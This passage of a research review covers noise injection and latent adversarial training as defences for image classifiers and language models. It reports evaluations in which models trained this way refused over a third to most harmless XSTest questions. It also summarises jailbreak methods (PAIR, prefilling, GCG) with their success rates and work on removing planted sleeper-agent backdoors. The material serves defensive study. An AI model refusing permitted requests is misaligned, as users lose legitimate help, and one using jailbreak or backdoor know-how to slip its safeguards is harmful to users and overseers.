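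If so, adding Gaussian noise to the images should have a similar effect, and it did. At low to medium epsilon, it generally protected the network better than noise in the hidden layer, while full-covariance noise in the second layer was better against strong attacks. Combining image noise with hidden-layer noise worked better than either alone, but the shape of the hidden-layer noise then mattered less.

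Natural changes to the images gave different results. Under motion blur, accuracy was 64% with full-covariance noise, 29% with diagonal or identity noise and 30% with none. Under rotation, accuracy was 63% with full covariance and about 30% with the others. These are the most convincing results for shaped noise because blur and rotation don't use gradients, so the gain can't come from noise disrupting an attack's gradients. However, the covariance came from the same type and strength of change used in the test. Noise based on one natural change usually gave little or no protection against another.

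### How strong the attacks were

Preble and colleagues do not report averaging gradients over noise draws. They list standard attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and specify only epsilon. They don't say clearly whether the test attacks ran through the noisy network. If they did, each step probably followed the gradient for a single noise draw. If the attacks ran on the network without noise, they were a kind of transfer attack. Either would be weaker than an attack with averaged gradients, so the reported accuracies could be too high.

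The noise was also very strong. An average variance of 2 means a standard deviation of about 1.4 per neuron, while the network's tanh units can only produce values between −1 and 1. If the noise is added after the tanh, its standard deviation exceeds the largest output a unit can produce, and the gradient from one noise draw may be a poor estimate of the average gradient.

The ranking of the three shapes is uncertain for the same reason. Full-covariance noise pushes activations in the directions that attacks use, where the loss changes quickly. It may therefore disturb the gradient more than identity noise of the same variance, and some of its 25-point lead over diagonal noise could come from weakening AutoPGD. The much smaller lead under Square Attack fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because full covariance also led by less at low epsilon, and Square Attack is weaker than AutoPGD.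 Repeating the AutoPGD test with, say, 100 draws per step would mostly settle the question.

PGD adversarial training did better than noise. Under PGD at an epsilon of 0.10, a network trained on 80% attacked images had 74% accuracy, and one with full-covariance noise had 57%. The true gap is probably wider than 17 points, because PGD had the exact gradient only for the adversarially trained network, which contains no noise. Preble and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training works better and present their method as a proof of concept. Their method needs less computation, since it attacks the training images once instead of at every weight update.

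### A vision transformer on CIFAR-10

In an appendix, Preble and colleagues tried the method on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. They fine-tuned a small pretrained one to more than 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and added the noise after its first block. To compute the covariance, they averaged the activation changes over the patches.

The best noise variance was 1 at an epsilon of 4/255 and 4 at 8/255. At those settings, full-covariance noise was significantly more robust to PGD than the other shapes. Each setting had only four runs, so if the significance test was two-sided, every full-covariance run must have beaten every run with the other noise shape in each comparison. That is unlikely to be luck in a single comparison, but the appendix highlights the best of five noise strengths for each epsilon. It doesn't vary the noisy layer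 or compare the method with adversarial training, so it shows little more than that the effect isn't limited to one small network.

### Colored noise injection

An earlier method learns the correlations by gradient descent. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extended Parametric Noise Injection, whose noise is independent for every weight. "Colored" means correlated, as opposed to independent "white" noise. Their covariance is

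$$\Sigma=\Lambda+VV^\top$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and $V$ has one row per weight and only a few columns, five in most experiments. To draw the noise, the network adds two parts:

$$\varepsilon=\Lambda^{1/2}\varepsilon_D+V\varepsilon_C$$

Here $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_C$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors. For example, if two weights have 0.01 on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ and a single column $V=(0.2, 0.2)$, each weight has a noise variance of 0.05 and their covariance is 0.04. Their correlation is 0.8, so the noise mostly raises or lowers both weights together. Five columns keep the number of parameters manageable, since a full matrix for a layer with 36,864 weights would have more than a billion entries.

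The network learns $\Lambda$ and $V$ during PGD adversarial training. The table gives results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 83.8 | 39.1 |
| Independent noise on weights | 82.8 | 46.1 |
| Colored noise on weights | 78.5 | 48.8 |
| Colored noise on activations | 83.4 | 45.5 |
| Colored noise on both | 77.1 | 46.1 |

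Compared with independent noise, colored noise on the weights gained 2.7 points on attacked images but lost 4.4 points on clean ones. The trade-off was better in a wider network with 28 layers, where colored noise gained 2.4 points and lost 0.2. The learned noise in that network grew so strong that training became very slow, and Zheltonozhskii and colleagues had to add weight decay to $V$ to limit the noise.

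Their seven-step attack was a weak test. With 100 PGD steps, accuracy with colored noise fell to about 33%. They say this confirms that the robustness is real, because the accuracy levels off, but they don't report the accuracy of adversarial training alone under 100 steps. The best available comparison is with NAttack, a black-box attack, which reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained ResNet-20 to 33.2% and that of the network with colored noise only to 48.9%. Both networks therefore had about 33% accuracy under the strongest attack reported for each, and the one without noise was five points more accurate on clean images. On this evidence, it isn't clear that colored noise adds any robustness.

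Like He and colleagues, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues got better results from noise on the weights than on the activations. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found the opposite. Its adversarially trained network, with hand-tuned noise on the image and the hidden layers, beat Parametric Noise Injection in most cases. Training the noise strengths usually made them too low and the network much less robust, so the disagreement may be due more to how the strengths were set than to where the noise was added. In the later *Adversarial robustness via noise injection in smoothed models*, Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues moved on to randomised smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over noisy copies of the image and can guarantee its performance within a bound.

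### VOneNet

Noise can also be modelled on biology. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) replaced the first block of a network with a fixed model of V1, the first area of the cortex that processes vision. They had noticed that the better a network's hidden layers predicted the responses of neurons in monkey V1, the better the network tended to resist small attacks (a correlation of 0.85 across 30 networks).

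The V1 block first applies filters that pick out edges and stripes of various sizes and orientations. Simple nonlinear functions then turn the results into activations, and each activation gets independent Gaussian noise with a variance equal to its value. This roughly matches real neurons, whose spike counts have a variance close to their mean. Dapello and colleagues scaled the average response to 0.324 spikes, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, so the noise is larger than the signal, as it probably was in Preble and colleagues' network. The noise covariance is diagonal and changes with every image, and attacks are not used to set it. Since the block is fixed, training can't scale the noise away here either.

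The rest of the network trains normally on ImageNet, without adversarial examples.

| Network (ResNet-50) | Clean (%) | White-box attacks (%) | Common corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.6 | 16.4 | 38.8 |
| PGD adversarial training | 62.4 | 52.3 | 32.3 |
| With V1 block | 71.7 | 51.1 | 40.0 |

The V1 block nearly matched adversarial training under attack and was nine points more accurate on clean images. However, the attacks were small: the pixel-bounded ones had an epsilon between a quarter of a brightness step and one step, while the adversarially trained network was trained against attacks of four steps. At such a small epsilon, clean accuracy strongly affects accuracy under attack, which favours the V1 block.

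Dapello and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten noise draws at each PGD step, so their attack was better suited to a noisy network than the attacks in the colored-noise study. Ten draws may still be too few, since averaging that many in the earlier pixel example would give the right sign only 62% of the time.

They also tested the network with its noise switched off during both the attack and the classification. More than half of the gain remained, so most of it came from the trained weights. In He and colleagues' ResNet-20, however, switching off the noise removed the whole gain. The same test would show how much Preble and colleagues' later layers had learned, and it takes no more computation than an ordinary attack.

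Noise was the most important part of the V1 block. A version trained without it lost 30.6 points under white-box attacks but gained 2.6 on clean images and 1.5 on corrupted ones. Adding the same noise to the first block of an ordinary ResNet-50 gave less than half of the full V1 block's improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions. The benefit of noise therefore depends on the features it is added to, which makes it hard to compare networks with different features by the layer that holds the noise.

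### Attacks that are small only in a hidden layer

The attacks described so far all limit how much the pixels change. Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki (2023) instead built images that lie far from the original in pixel space but close to it in a hidden layer, according to IRCN (2023), the neuroscience institute where Ohki is a deputy director. A typical network classified one of these images, a picture of a bird, as a monkey. Such images fall outside the field's usual definition of an adversarial example because they don't have to stay within a small epsilon of the original.

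Researchers tried adding noise to the input and to the hidden layers. IRCN reports that noise in a later hidden layer made the network less vulnerable to adversarial images. A simple example shows why the position could matter. Suppose the shallow layers shrink a change to the image from a length of 1 to 0.1, and the deep layers then amplify it enough to change the answer. Noise of size 0.1 in the hidden layer is as large as the shrunken change, so training with it should teach the deep layers to ignore changes of that size. The same amount of noise in the pixels is only a tenth as large as the original change.

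According to the University of Tokyo, the defence works only on this specific kind of attack, and Ukita expects that future attackers might find ways around the noise. The result doesn't contradict Preble and colleagues' finding that noise works best in the shallow layers, because the attacks in that study were small in the pixels and could grow as they passed through the network, while Ukita and Ohki chose theirs to be small at a hidden layer.

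## Hidden-state perturbations in language models

Researchers also train language models with worst-case noise in the hidden layers. This method, called latent adversarial training (LAT), started with image classifiers.

### Origin in image classifiers

In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) attacked the activations of one hidden layer in networks trained with PGD adversarial training, leaving the image unchanged. Robustness mostly fell as the attack moved to deeper layers, then recovered somewhat in the last few.

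To set the bound at layer $i$, they measured how far an ordinary attack on the image moves that layer's activations $h_i$:

$$\epsilon_i\propto\operatorname{mean}_x\,\|h_i(x)-h_i(x')\|_\infty$$

This gives each layer its own amount of noise, which Adversarial Noise Propagation does not do. But the norm measures only the largest change in any activation, and the attacker is then allowed to change every activation by that much. Suppose an image attack changes one activation by 1 and 99 others by 0.1. The change has a Euclidean length of 1.4, but a bound of 1 on each activation allows a length of up to 10. This loose bound may explain some of the weakness that Kumari and colleagues found in hidden layers.

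The training method fine-tunes the robust network for a few more epochs on two losses, one for attacked images (weight 0.2) and one for attacked activations (weight 0.8). The table shows CIFAR-10 results after two epochs.

| Fine-tuning | Clean (%) | PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3 | 47.1 | 46.2 |
| Gaussian noise in the hidden layer | 87.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 |
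| LAT | 87.8 | 53.8 | 53.0 |

Random noise in the same layer did not improve robustness, and noise from a single FGSM step improved it only a little (48.8%). The gain from LAT held up fairly well under AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports 49.1% accuracy for the LAT network and 44.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, a lead of 5.1 points, compared with 6.9 in the 100-step column above.

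In the 2019 tables of Liu and colleagues, "LAT" stands for Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa's layer-wise method, not this one.

### The untargeted form

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, called a hidden state, which every layer updates. An attacker who edits the text can only swap whole tokens, but hidden states vary continuously, so PGD can perturb them in small steps, as it does with pixels.

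Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at a chosen layer into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns the text $x$ into hidden states, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns hidden states into an output. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

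For each batch of text, the procedure is:

1. Run the text through the model as far as the chosen layer.
2. Use PGD to find the perturbation $\delta$, within the bound, that most raises the loss on the desired output $y$.
3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and update the weights so that the model produces $y$ anyway.

After training, the model runs without perturbations.

Casper and colleagues use latent adversarial training (LAT) to protect a deployed model against failures that its developers have not found, such as a trojan (or backdoor), a trigger planted through the training data that makes the model misbehave. They do not expect anyone to attack the deployed model's hidden states directly. They compared LAT with random noise of the same size and with adversarial training on the input, which for text meant perturbing the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They trained each version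 at several noise strengths and compared the best available trade-offs between clean performance and robustness.

LAT did much better on images than on text. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it improved the trade-off by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on and for trojans triggered by a small patch. Its advantage was 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features of an image, and about 1% in a text classifier. In the language model Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed one set of trojans better than adversarial training when the fine-tuning text came from one dataset, but worse when it came from another. In some settings, all three kinds of training entrenched the trojan.

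Casper and colleagues also tried scaling the perturbation with the spread of each neuron's activations, and found no clear difference. This suggests the networks were not reducing the effect of the fixed-size perturbation by scaling up their activations.

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) still uses random noise. It proposes fine-tuning with random perturbations in selected layers for 20 steps, then blending the new weights with the old ones to preserve the model's reasoning.

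### The targeted form

An untargeted attack only pushes the model away from the desired output. If there are only two possible outputs, this is the same as pushing it towards the wrong one. But a language model has a vast number of wrong outputs, most of them harmless nonsense, so the attack can raise the loss without producing the behaviour that training is supposed to prevent.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore gave the attack a destination. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde y$, and the attack solves

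$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, the attack and the model have mirror-image losses. With all probabilities computed under the perturbation, these are

$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log P(\tilde y)-\log\big(1-P(y)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log P(y)-\log\big(1-P(\tilde y)\big)$$

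In a simplified example where each answer is a single token, the model refuses with probability 0.7 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.2. The attack's loss is then 2.81 and the model's is 0.58. A perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.6 lowers the attack's loss to 0.87 and raises the model's to 2.12. Training then updates the weights to lower the model's loss under this perturbation.

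The attack perturbs the hidden states of the request but not those of the answer. Another loss term, computed without perturbations, keeps the model useful on ordinary conversations. In the Llama-3 experiments, this term was the KL divergence from the original model's output.

The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-instruct, averaged over three training runs. Refusal training uses the same defence loss without an attack.

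| | Original (%) | Refusal training (%) | With LAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success** | | | |
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling (attacker begins the answer) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt (gradient-guided token search) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG (gradient-guided search for a suffix) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
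| Many example dialogues plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| **General ability** | | | |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge test) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The last column also includes adversarial training on the embeddings, so the table does not isolate the effect of the hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues did test training on the embeddings alone with Llama-2-7B-chat, and training on the hidden layers as well gave the best robustness on average.

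The success rates also depend on the automatic grader. The measured success rate of PAIR attacks on the original model was 8.9% with one grader and 54.0% with another. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the ranking of methods was similar under both.

LAT's clearest advantage is that it needs less compute than R2D2, which searches for adversarial suffixes during training. The LAT runs needed nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. LAT used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2.

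Targeting the training attack at a specific harmful answer seems to improve robustness. When Sheshadri and colleagues removed the harmful answer from that attack's objective, robustness was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) tested LAT and targeted LAT against six jailbreak methods. On average, 18.2% of attacks succeeded against LAT and 7.5% against targeted LAT. Most of that gap came from one method, which succeeded 75% of the time against LAT and 30% against targeted LAT.

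### Backdoors and unwanted knowledge

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT on five language models with planted backdoors. Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, did little to remove most of the backdoors and strengthened one. Adding LAT worked much better in all five models. When the trigger was present, one model's answers had a safety score of −6.95 initially, −1.27 after preference training and 2.78 with LAT. The trainers did not know the trigger, but examples of harmful text gave them a rough idea of what it made the model do. The results don't show that LAT can remove a backdoor whose effect nobody suspects, so Sheshadri and colleagues claim too much when they call LAT a solution to "sleeper agent" backdoors, which survive safety training.

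Results for removing dangerous knowledge were weaker. A standard unlearning method cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT cut it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But retraining on two examples, up to 20 times over, raised accuracy to 55.4% with LAT and 63.0% without it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filters dangerous material out of the training data instead, describes LAT's earlier gains against such tampering as "modest", and uses LAT combined with another defence as a baseline.

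### Hidden states that no text can produce

A perturbed hidden state may not correspond to any prompt. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible 20-token prompts is finite, about $10^{90}$. The hidden states of such a prompt at one layer consist of 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers that can vary continuously, so almost every point within the perturbation bound belongs to no prompt. *MixAT* (2025) argues that this is why models trained on continuous perturbations often remain vulnerable to attacks made of real text.

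Casper and colleagues accept that hidden-state perturbations can go beyond what known inputs can produce, and regard this as an advantage. Developers cannot search all possible inputs, and such a perturbation may activate a fault that nobody has yet found a way to trigger. To keep the perturbations relevant, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range that occurs in the current batch.

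This reply addresses only the states in LAT's search region that no text produces. The region also leaves out some states that text does produce. If an attacker rephrases a 20-token request in 25 tokens, the new prompt has five more hidden vectors, and no perturbation of the original 20 can represent it. Robustness within the bound may carry over to the rephrased request, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

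*MixAT* reports attacks on the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. GCG never succeeded, while persuasive paraphrases succeeded on 22.5% of requests and human-written jailbreaks on 25.0%. These results only partly fit the argument about rephrasing, because a GCG suffix also lengthens the prompt, yet LAT stopped it completely.

The MixAT method first paraphrases the harmful request and then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrase, so it searches around a prompt that an attacker might really use.

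### Which layers to perturb

The best layer differed between studies and between datasets. On CIFAR-10, Kumari and colleagues found that robustness rose as they moved the perturbation deeper, then fell in the last layers. The eleventh of their sampled layers was best on CIFAR-10 and the seventh on CIFAR-100, although the two networks differed only in their output layer. The exact choice may not matter much, though. Picking one of four layers at random for each update gave 53.5% accuracy under PGD, against 53.8% for the best single layer.

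Casper and colleagues perturbed the output of the last residual block in the ResNet-50, but a shallow layer in the language models, the third of 24 or the fourth of 32. They compared layers systematically in the text classifier, setting the perturbation bound to a fixed share of the activations' size at each layer, which is fairer than using the same absolute bound for every layer. Most shallow layers did well, and the third did best. The score they plotted averages clean performance and robustness, so it doesn't show which layer is best for robustness alone.

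Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by perturbing several layers at once. They settled on four layers spread through the network, using 8, 16, 24 and 30 for jailbreaks and 4, 12, 20 and 28 for backdoors. However, each layer had its own bound, and with equal bounds, noise in four layers has twice the combined Euclidean length of noise in one, so some of the benefit could come from a stronger attack. They tuned the bound in every experiment, which reduces this problem, but published no layer-by-layer results. For one of the unlearning methods, which scrambles the activations of a particular layer, perturbing the activations just before that layer worked best.

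Later work has mostly followed this recipe. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a baseline, perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies LAT to three models of seven to nine billion parameters to stop them leaking information. It perturbs four layers, at about 20, 45, 70 and 90% of the model's depth. *Deep Ignorance* uses six layers. None of these choices comes with a published comparison of layers, so their similarity shows that the recipe is convenient, but not that these layers matter most.

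### Independent tests

*MixAT* has the most detailed outside test of LAT. The paper ran seven kinds of attack on 40 harmful requests and counted a request as broken if at least one attack succeeded. The last column of the table gives the share of harmless questions each model answered in XSTest, a set designed to catch models that refuse too much.

| Llama-3-8B | Requests broken (%) | MMLU (%) | Easy science questions (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
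|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | 60.8 | 79.1 | 98.0 |
| LAT, released model | 40.0 | 58.3 | 73.1 | 63.6 |
| LAT, retrained from the public code | 67.5 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 84.4 |
| MixAT | 25.0 | 59.1 | 80.4 | 40.0 |

LAT more than halved the number of broken requests in the released model, but the combined figure of 40% is far above any individual figure in Sheshadri and colleagues' table. The combined figure is more realistic because an attacker can try several methods. The released model also refused or failed to answer over a third of the harmless questions in XSTest, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no loss on their own set of harmless requests. MixAT was more robust still, but it answered even fewer harmless questions, so part of its advantage may come from refusing more often.

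The retrained copy was much worse than the released model. The gap in robustness was 11 of only 40 requests, and chance variation in the attacks could explain some of it, since three repeats of the attacks on a single model with another defence succeeded on 40, 55 and 70% of requests. But it can't explain the 15-point drop on easy science questions. The two models do differ, which suggests that the outcome depends on settings that are hard to get right. Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both warn that LAT is difficult to tune.

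On other models, the same researchers found that LAT gave little benefit or greatly reduced general ability. One LAT version of Zephyr-7B still broke on 97.5% of requests, against 100% for the original. Another broke on 52.5%, but its MMLU score fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model on which they tried LAT, went from breaking on 100% of requests to 75%, and lost five points on MMLU. These researchers were promoting a rival method and had less reason to tune LAT well, but they used its public code, so a new user might expect similar results.

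People still choose LAT because it is cheap. Training Llama-3-8B with it took 85 minutes on a single GPU and cost about $7. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses targeted LAT to train a model to reject undesirable statements about personality while the perturbation pushes it to agree with them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists LAT among the general defences against jailbreaks, but doubts that training can make a model completely robust, because the same problem in image classifiers has been largely unsolved for a decade.

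## Experiments that isolate single layers

Most of the evidence on layers so far is a by-product of developing methods. Researchers tried a method at a few depths and kept the depth that worked best. Other experiments start from a trained network, change one part at a time and measure the effect. Their findings about depth also conflict, partly because the experiments change different things.

### Retraining part of a network

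Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tested which weights need to be trained on attacked images. They split two ResNets and two VGGs into six modules each, from the first convolutions to the final classifier. After training a whole network on clean images, they reset the modules on one side of a chosen cut-off to random weights. They then retrained those modules on an equal mix of clean images and PGD examples, keeping the other side frozen. In the reverse experiment, they started from an adversarially trained network and retrained part of it on clean images. For CIFAR-10, they trained with seven-step PGD at epsilon 8 and tested with 200 steps.

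In all four networks on CIFAR-10, retraining from the input up to the cut-off made the network robust, but retraining only the deep modules did not. The paper presents these results as graphs without exact numbers. In the reverse experiment, retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network on clean images removed its robustness and barely changed its clean accuracy.

Frozen shallow layers can limit how well later layers resist attacks. Suppose the shallow layers reduce each image to one number, 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a permitted change to the image can move that number by up to 1.5. An attacked cat can then land anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, and an attacked dog anywhere from −2.5 to 0.5. Later layers cannot distinguish cats from dogs when the value is between −0.5 and 0.5. If retraining the shallow layers limits the movement to less than 1, the ranges no longer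 overlap, and the original deep layers can stay unchanged.

Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the cut-off through a ResNet-18 one layer at a time. The first layer gave the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. The seven convolutions nearest the input contain only about 3% of the network's weights. They then tried every combination of modules to see whether a mixture of shallow and deep ones worked better. Median robust accuracy fell whenever the initial modules had not been trained on attacked images.

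Deeper modules mattered more on larger images. On ImageNet, where only a ResNet-50 was tested, the middle modules were also important. The paper suggests that the shallow modules have too few weights to provide robustness alone. However, a ResNet-50's weights are distributed almost the same way on CIFAR-10, where the shallow modules were enough, so the difficulty of the task must matter too. The ImageNet networks were also trained on a one-step attack at epsilon 4, which makes results on the two datasets hard to compare. The paper concludes that retraining only the early layers is both necessary and sufficient for robustness, which fits the CIFAR-10 results but is too strong for ImageNet.

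### Resetting a layer to its initial weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a network on clean images, reset one layer's weights to their initial random values and, without retraining, measured the error on clean test images. They call a layer "critical" if resetting it destroys the network's accuracy and "ambient" if resetting it makes almost no difference.

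In a small fully connected network for MNIST, only the first layer was critical. VGG networks were also sensitive in their shallow layers and tolerant in their deep ones. ResNets had critical layers at several depths, often in the first block of a stage. The table gives error rates for two ResNets. The "one block reset" column averages over all residual blocks except the first in each stage, and the last two columns change all of those blocks at once.

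| Dataset and network | Full network (%) | One block reset (%) | Blocks never trained (%) | Blocks removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

These figures measure how much a network depends on a layer's trained weights. They don't measure resistance to attack, because the images are clean and the networks had almost no robustness to begin with. A network may need a first layer that detects edges yet be fooled by any attack, and a layer it can do without may still amplify a perturbation.

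Zhang, Bengio and Singer make the same distinction, and they separately tested a defence against attacks. Each time the network classified an image, they replaced randomly chosen residual blocks with untrained ones. In the network where this helped most, accuracy rose from 12.8% to 71.2% under FGSM, but only from 0.3% to 9.7% under PGD. They expect that an attack designed for randomised networks might break the defence completely.

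Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the resets on ResNet-50 networks and measured accuracy under attack. Resetting shallow layers tended to make an ordinary network more robust, which they take as more evidence that the vulnerability lies in those layers. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because a broken network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10% of the time, with or without an attack, while a working but undefended network scores close to zero under attack. A more informative result is that their adversarially trained network was highly sensitive to resets of its initial layers and the ordinary one was not, so adversarial training must have changed those layers considerably.

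*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) similarly reports that shallow layers become robust to natural corruptions early in ordinary training and then lose that robustness. The result doesn't cover adversarial attacks, but it also suggests that ordinary training makes the shallow layers more fragile.

A reset or deletion measures robustness properly only if accuracy under attack falls by more than the loss of clean accuracy would explain. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) provides this comparison for individual weights. Its method trains the 5% of weights that matter most for robustness, according to their gradients on attacked images. The table shows the effect of removing 5% of the trained network's weights, chosen in three ways. The last column divides accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

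| Weights set to zero | Clean (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.4 | 0.54 |
| Random 5% | 76.4 | 39.9 | 0.52 |
| 5% chosen by magnitude | 62.7 | 18.8 | 0.30 |
| 5% most critical for robustness | 30.6 | 6.2 | 0.20 |

The critical weights clearly matter especially for robustness, because the ratio falls from 0.54 to 0.20. They also matter for clean images, so there is no separate set of weights here that serves only robustness. The result partly follows from the setup, since these are the weights that adversarial training adjusted. Even so, training only 1% of the weights instead of 5% lowered accuracy under PGD by just 0.7 points, so robustness seems to depend on a small part of the network. This is consistent with the result for the first seven layers of the ResNet-18, which contain 3% of its weights, although critical weights can lie at any depth.

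### Penalising one layer at a time

Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, found the opposite pattern. Their method adds two terms to the usual loss $L_{\text{CE}}$:

$$L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_l I(X,h_l)-\beta\sum_l I(Y,h_l)$$

$I$ measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other. The first sum penalises details of the image $X$ that remain in the activations $h_l$, and the second rewards information in them that predicts the label $Y$. $I$ is hard to compute exactly, so Xu and colleagues used a simpler statistical measure instead.

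A separate VGG-16 was trained on CIFAR-10 for each choice of penalised layers, without adversarial examples. The table gives each network's accuracy under ten-step PGD at epsilon 8.

| Penalised layers | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of convolutional blocks 1 to 4 | 89.3–90.5 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Convolutional block 5 | 89.6 | 8.3 |
| First fully connected layer | 91.0 | 9.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 91.0 | 3.3 |
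| All layers | 92.0 | 25.6 |
| Block 5 and both fully connected layers | 91.0 | 35.9 |

Penalising the shallow layers alone had no effect on accuracy under attack, and leaving them out of the full penalty raised it by ten points. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the penalty again helped only when applied to the deepest layers.

However, Xu and colleagues got the 35.9% by combining the penalty with a mask that removes the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label. In their ablation, the penalty without the mask gave 12.4% and the mask without the penalty gave 0.2%. The full method gave only 5.4% with a ResNet-18, which means much of the effect is specific to VGG-16.

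The network was also weaker against an attack designed for it. When PGD maximised the full training loss, including the two extra terms, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 15.4%. The same attack with 100 steps left accuracy at 22.6%. More steps should not make an attack weaker, so neither figure is likely to be the true minimum. Xu and colleagues call the method robust to this attack, which overstates the result because the network lost more than half its remaining accuracy. They did not run this attack on the version that penalises all layers, so it's unclear whether the deep layers would keep their ten-point lead.

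A penalty on one block's activations also trains the earlier blocks, because the activations depend on their weights. A penalty on block 5 therefore trains blocks 1 to 5, while a penalty on block 1 trains only block 1. So the experiment doesn't show that robustness can arise in the deep layers while the shallow ones stay the same.

*Robust Experts* (2025) also got its best results by changing a deep layer, in this case by adding capacity. It replaces a convolution with several alternatives, called experts, and a gate that selects among them. In adversarially trained ResNets on CIFAR-100, replacing a single convolution worked best at the fourth convolution of the last stage, where it also outperformed replacing all the layers. The rest of the network was also trained on attacked images, so extra capacity may help most in a deep layer even if robustness also requires training the shallow layers.

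### Editing activations at test time

Two studies from 2025 edit the activations without changing the weights. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) score each neuron's importance as its activation multiplied by its gradient. They then find the neurons that rank among the most important for attacked images but not for clean ones, and multiply their outputs by 0.1.

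On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this edit raised the accuracy of a 12-layer vision transformer under 100-step PGD from 11.7% to 71.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. Editing only the first layer restored most of the accuracy under attack, and also editing later layers changed little. Editing only the last few layers left accuracy under attack near zero.

The defence is probably weaker than these numbers suggest. Islam and colleagues created the attacked images in advance, apparently on the unedited network, and report no attack that takes the editing into account. Editing the first layer changes the input to all eleven later layers, which may be enough to disrupt an attack tuned to the original network, whereas editing the last layer leaves the first eleven unchanged. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the first layer would show how much of the gain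 comes from choosing the right ones.

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) compares how often and how strongly each neuron responds to clean and attacked inputs. It then pulls the activations of selected neurons towards a typical clean value. The printed formula works only for activations above that value. If a neuron is at 2 and its clean value is 5, the formula moves it to −1. The text describes the intended result correctly, so the code probably implements it correctly.

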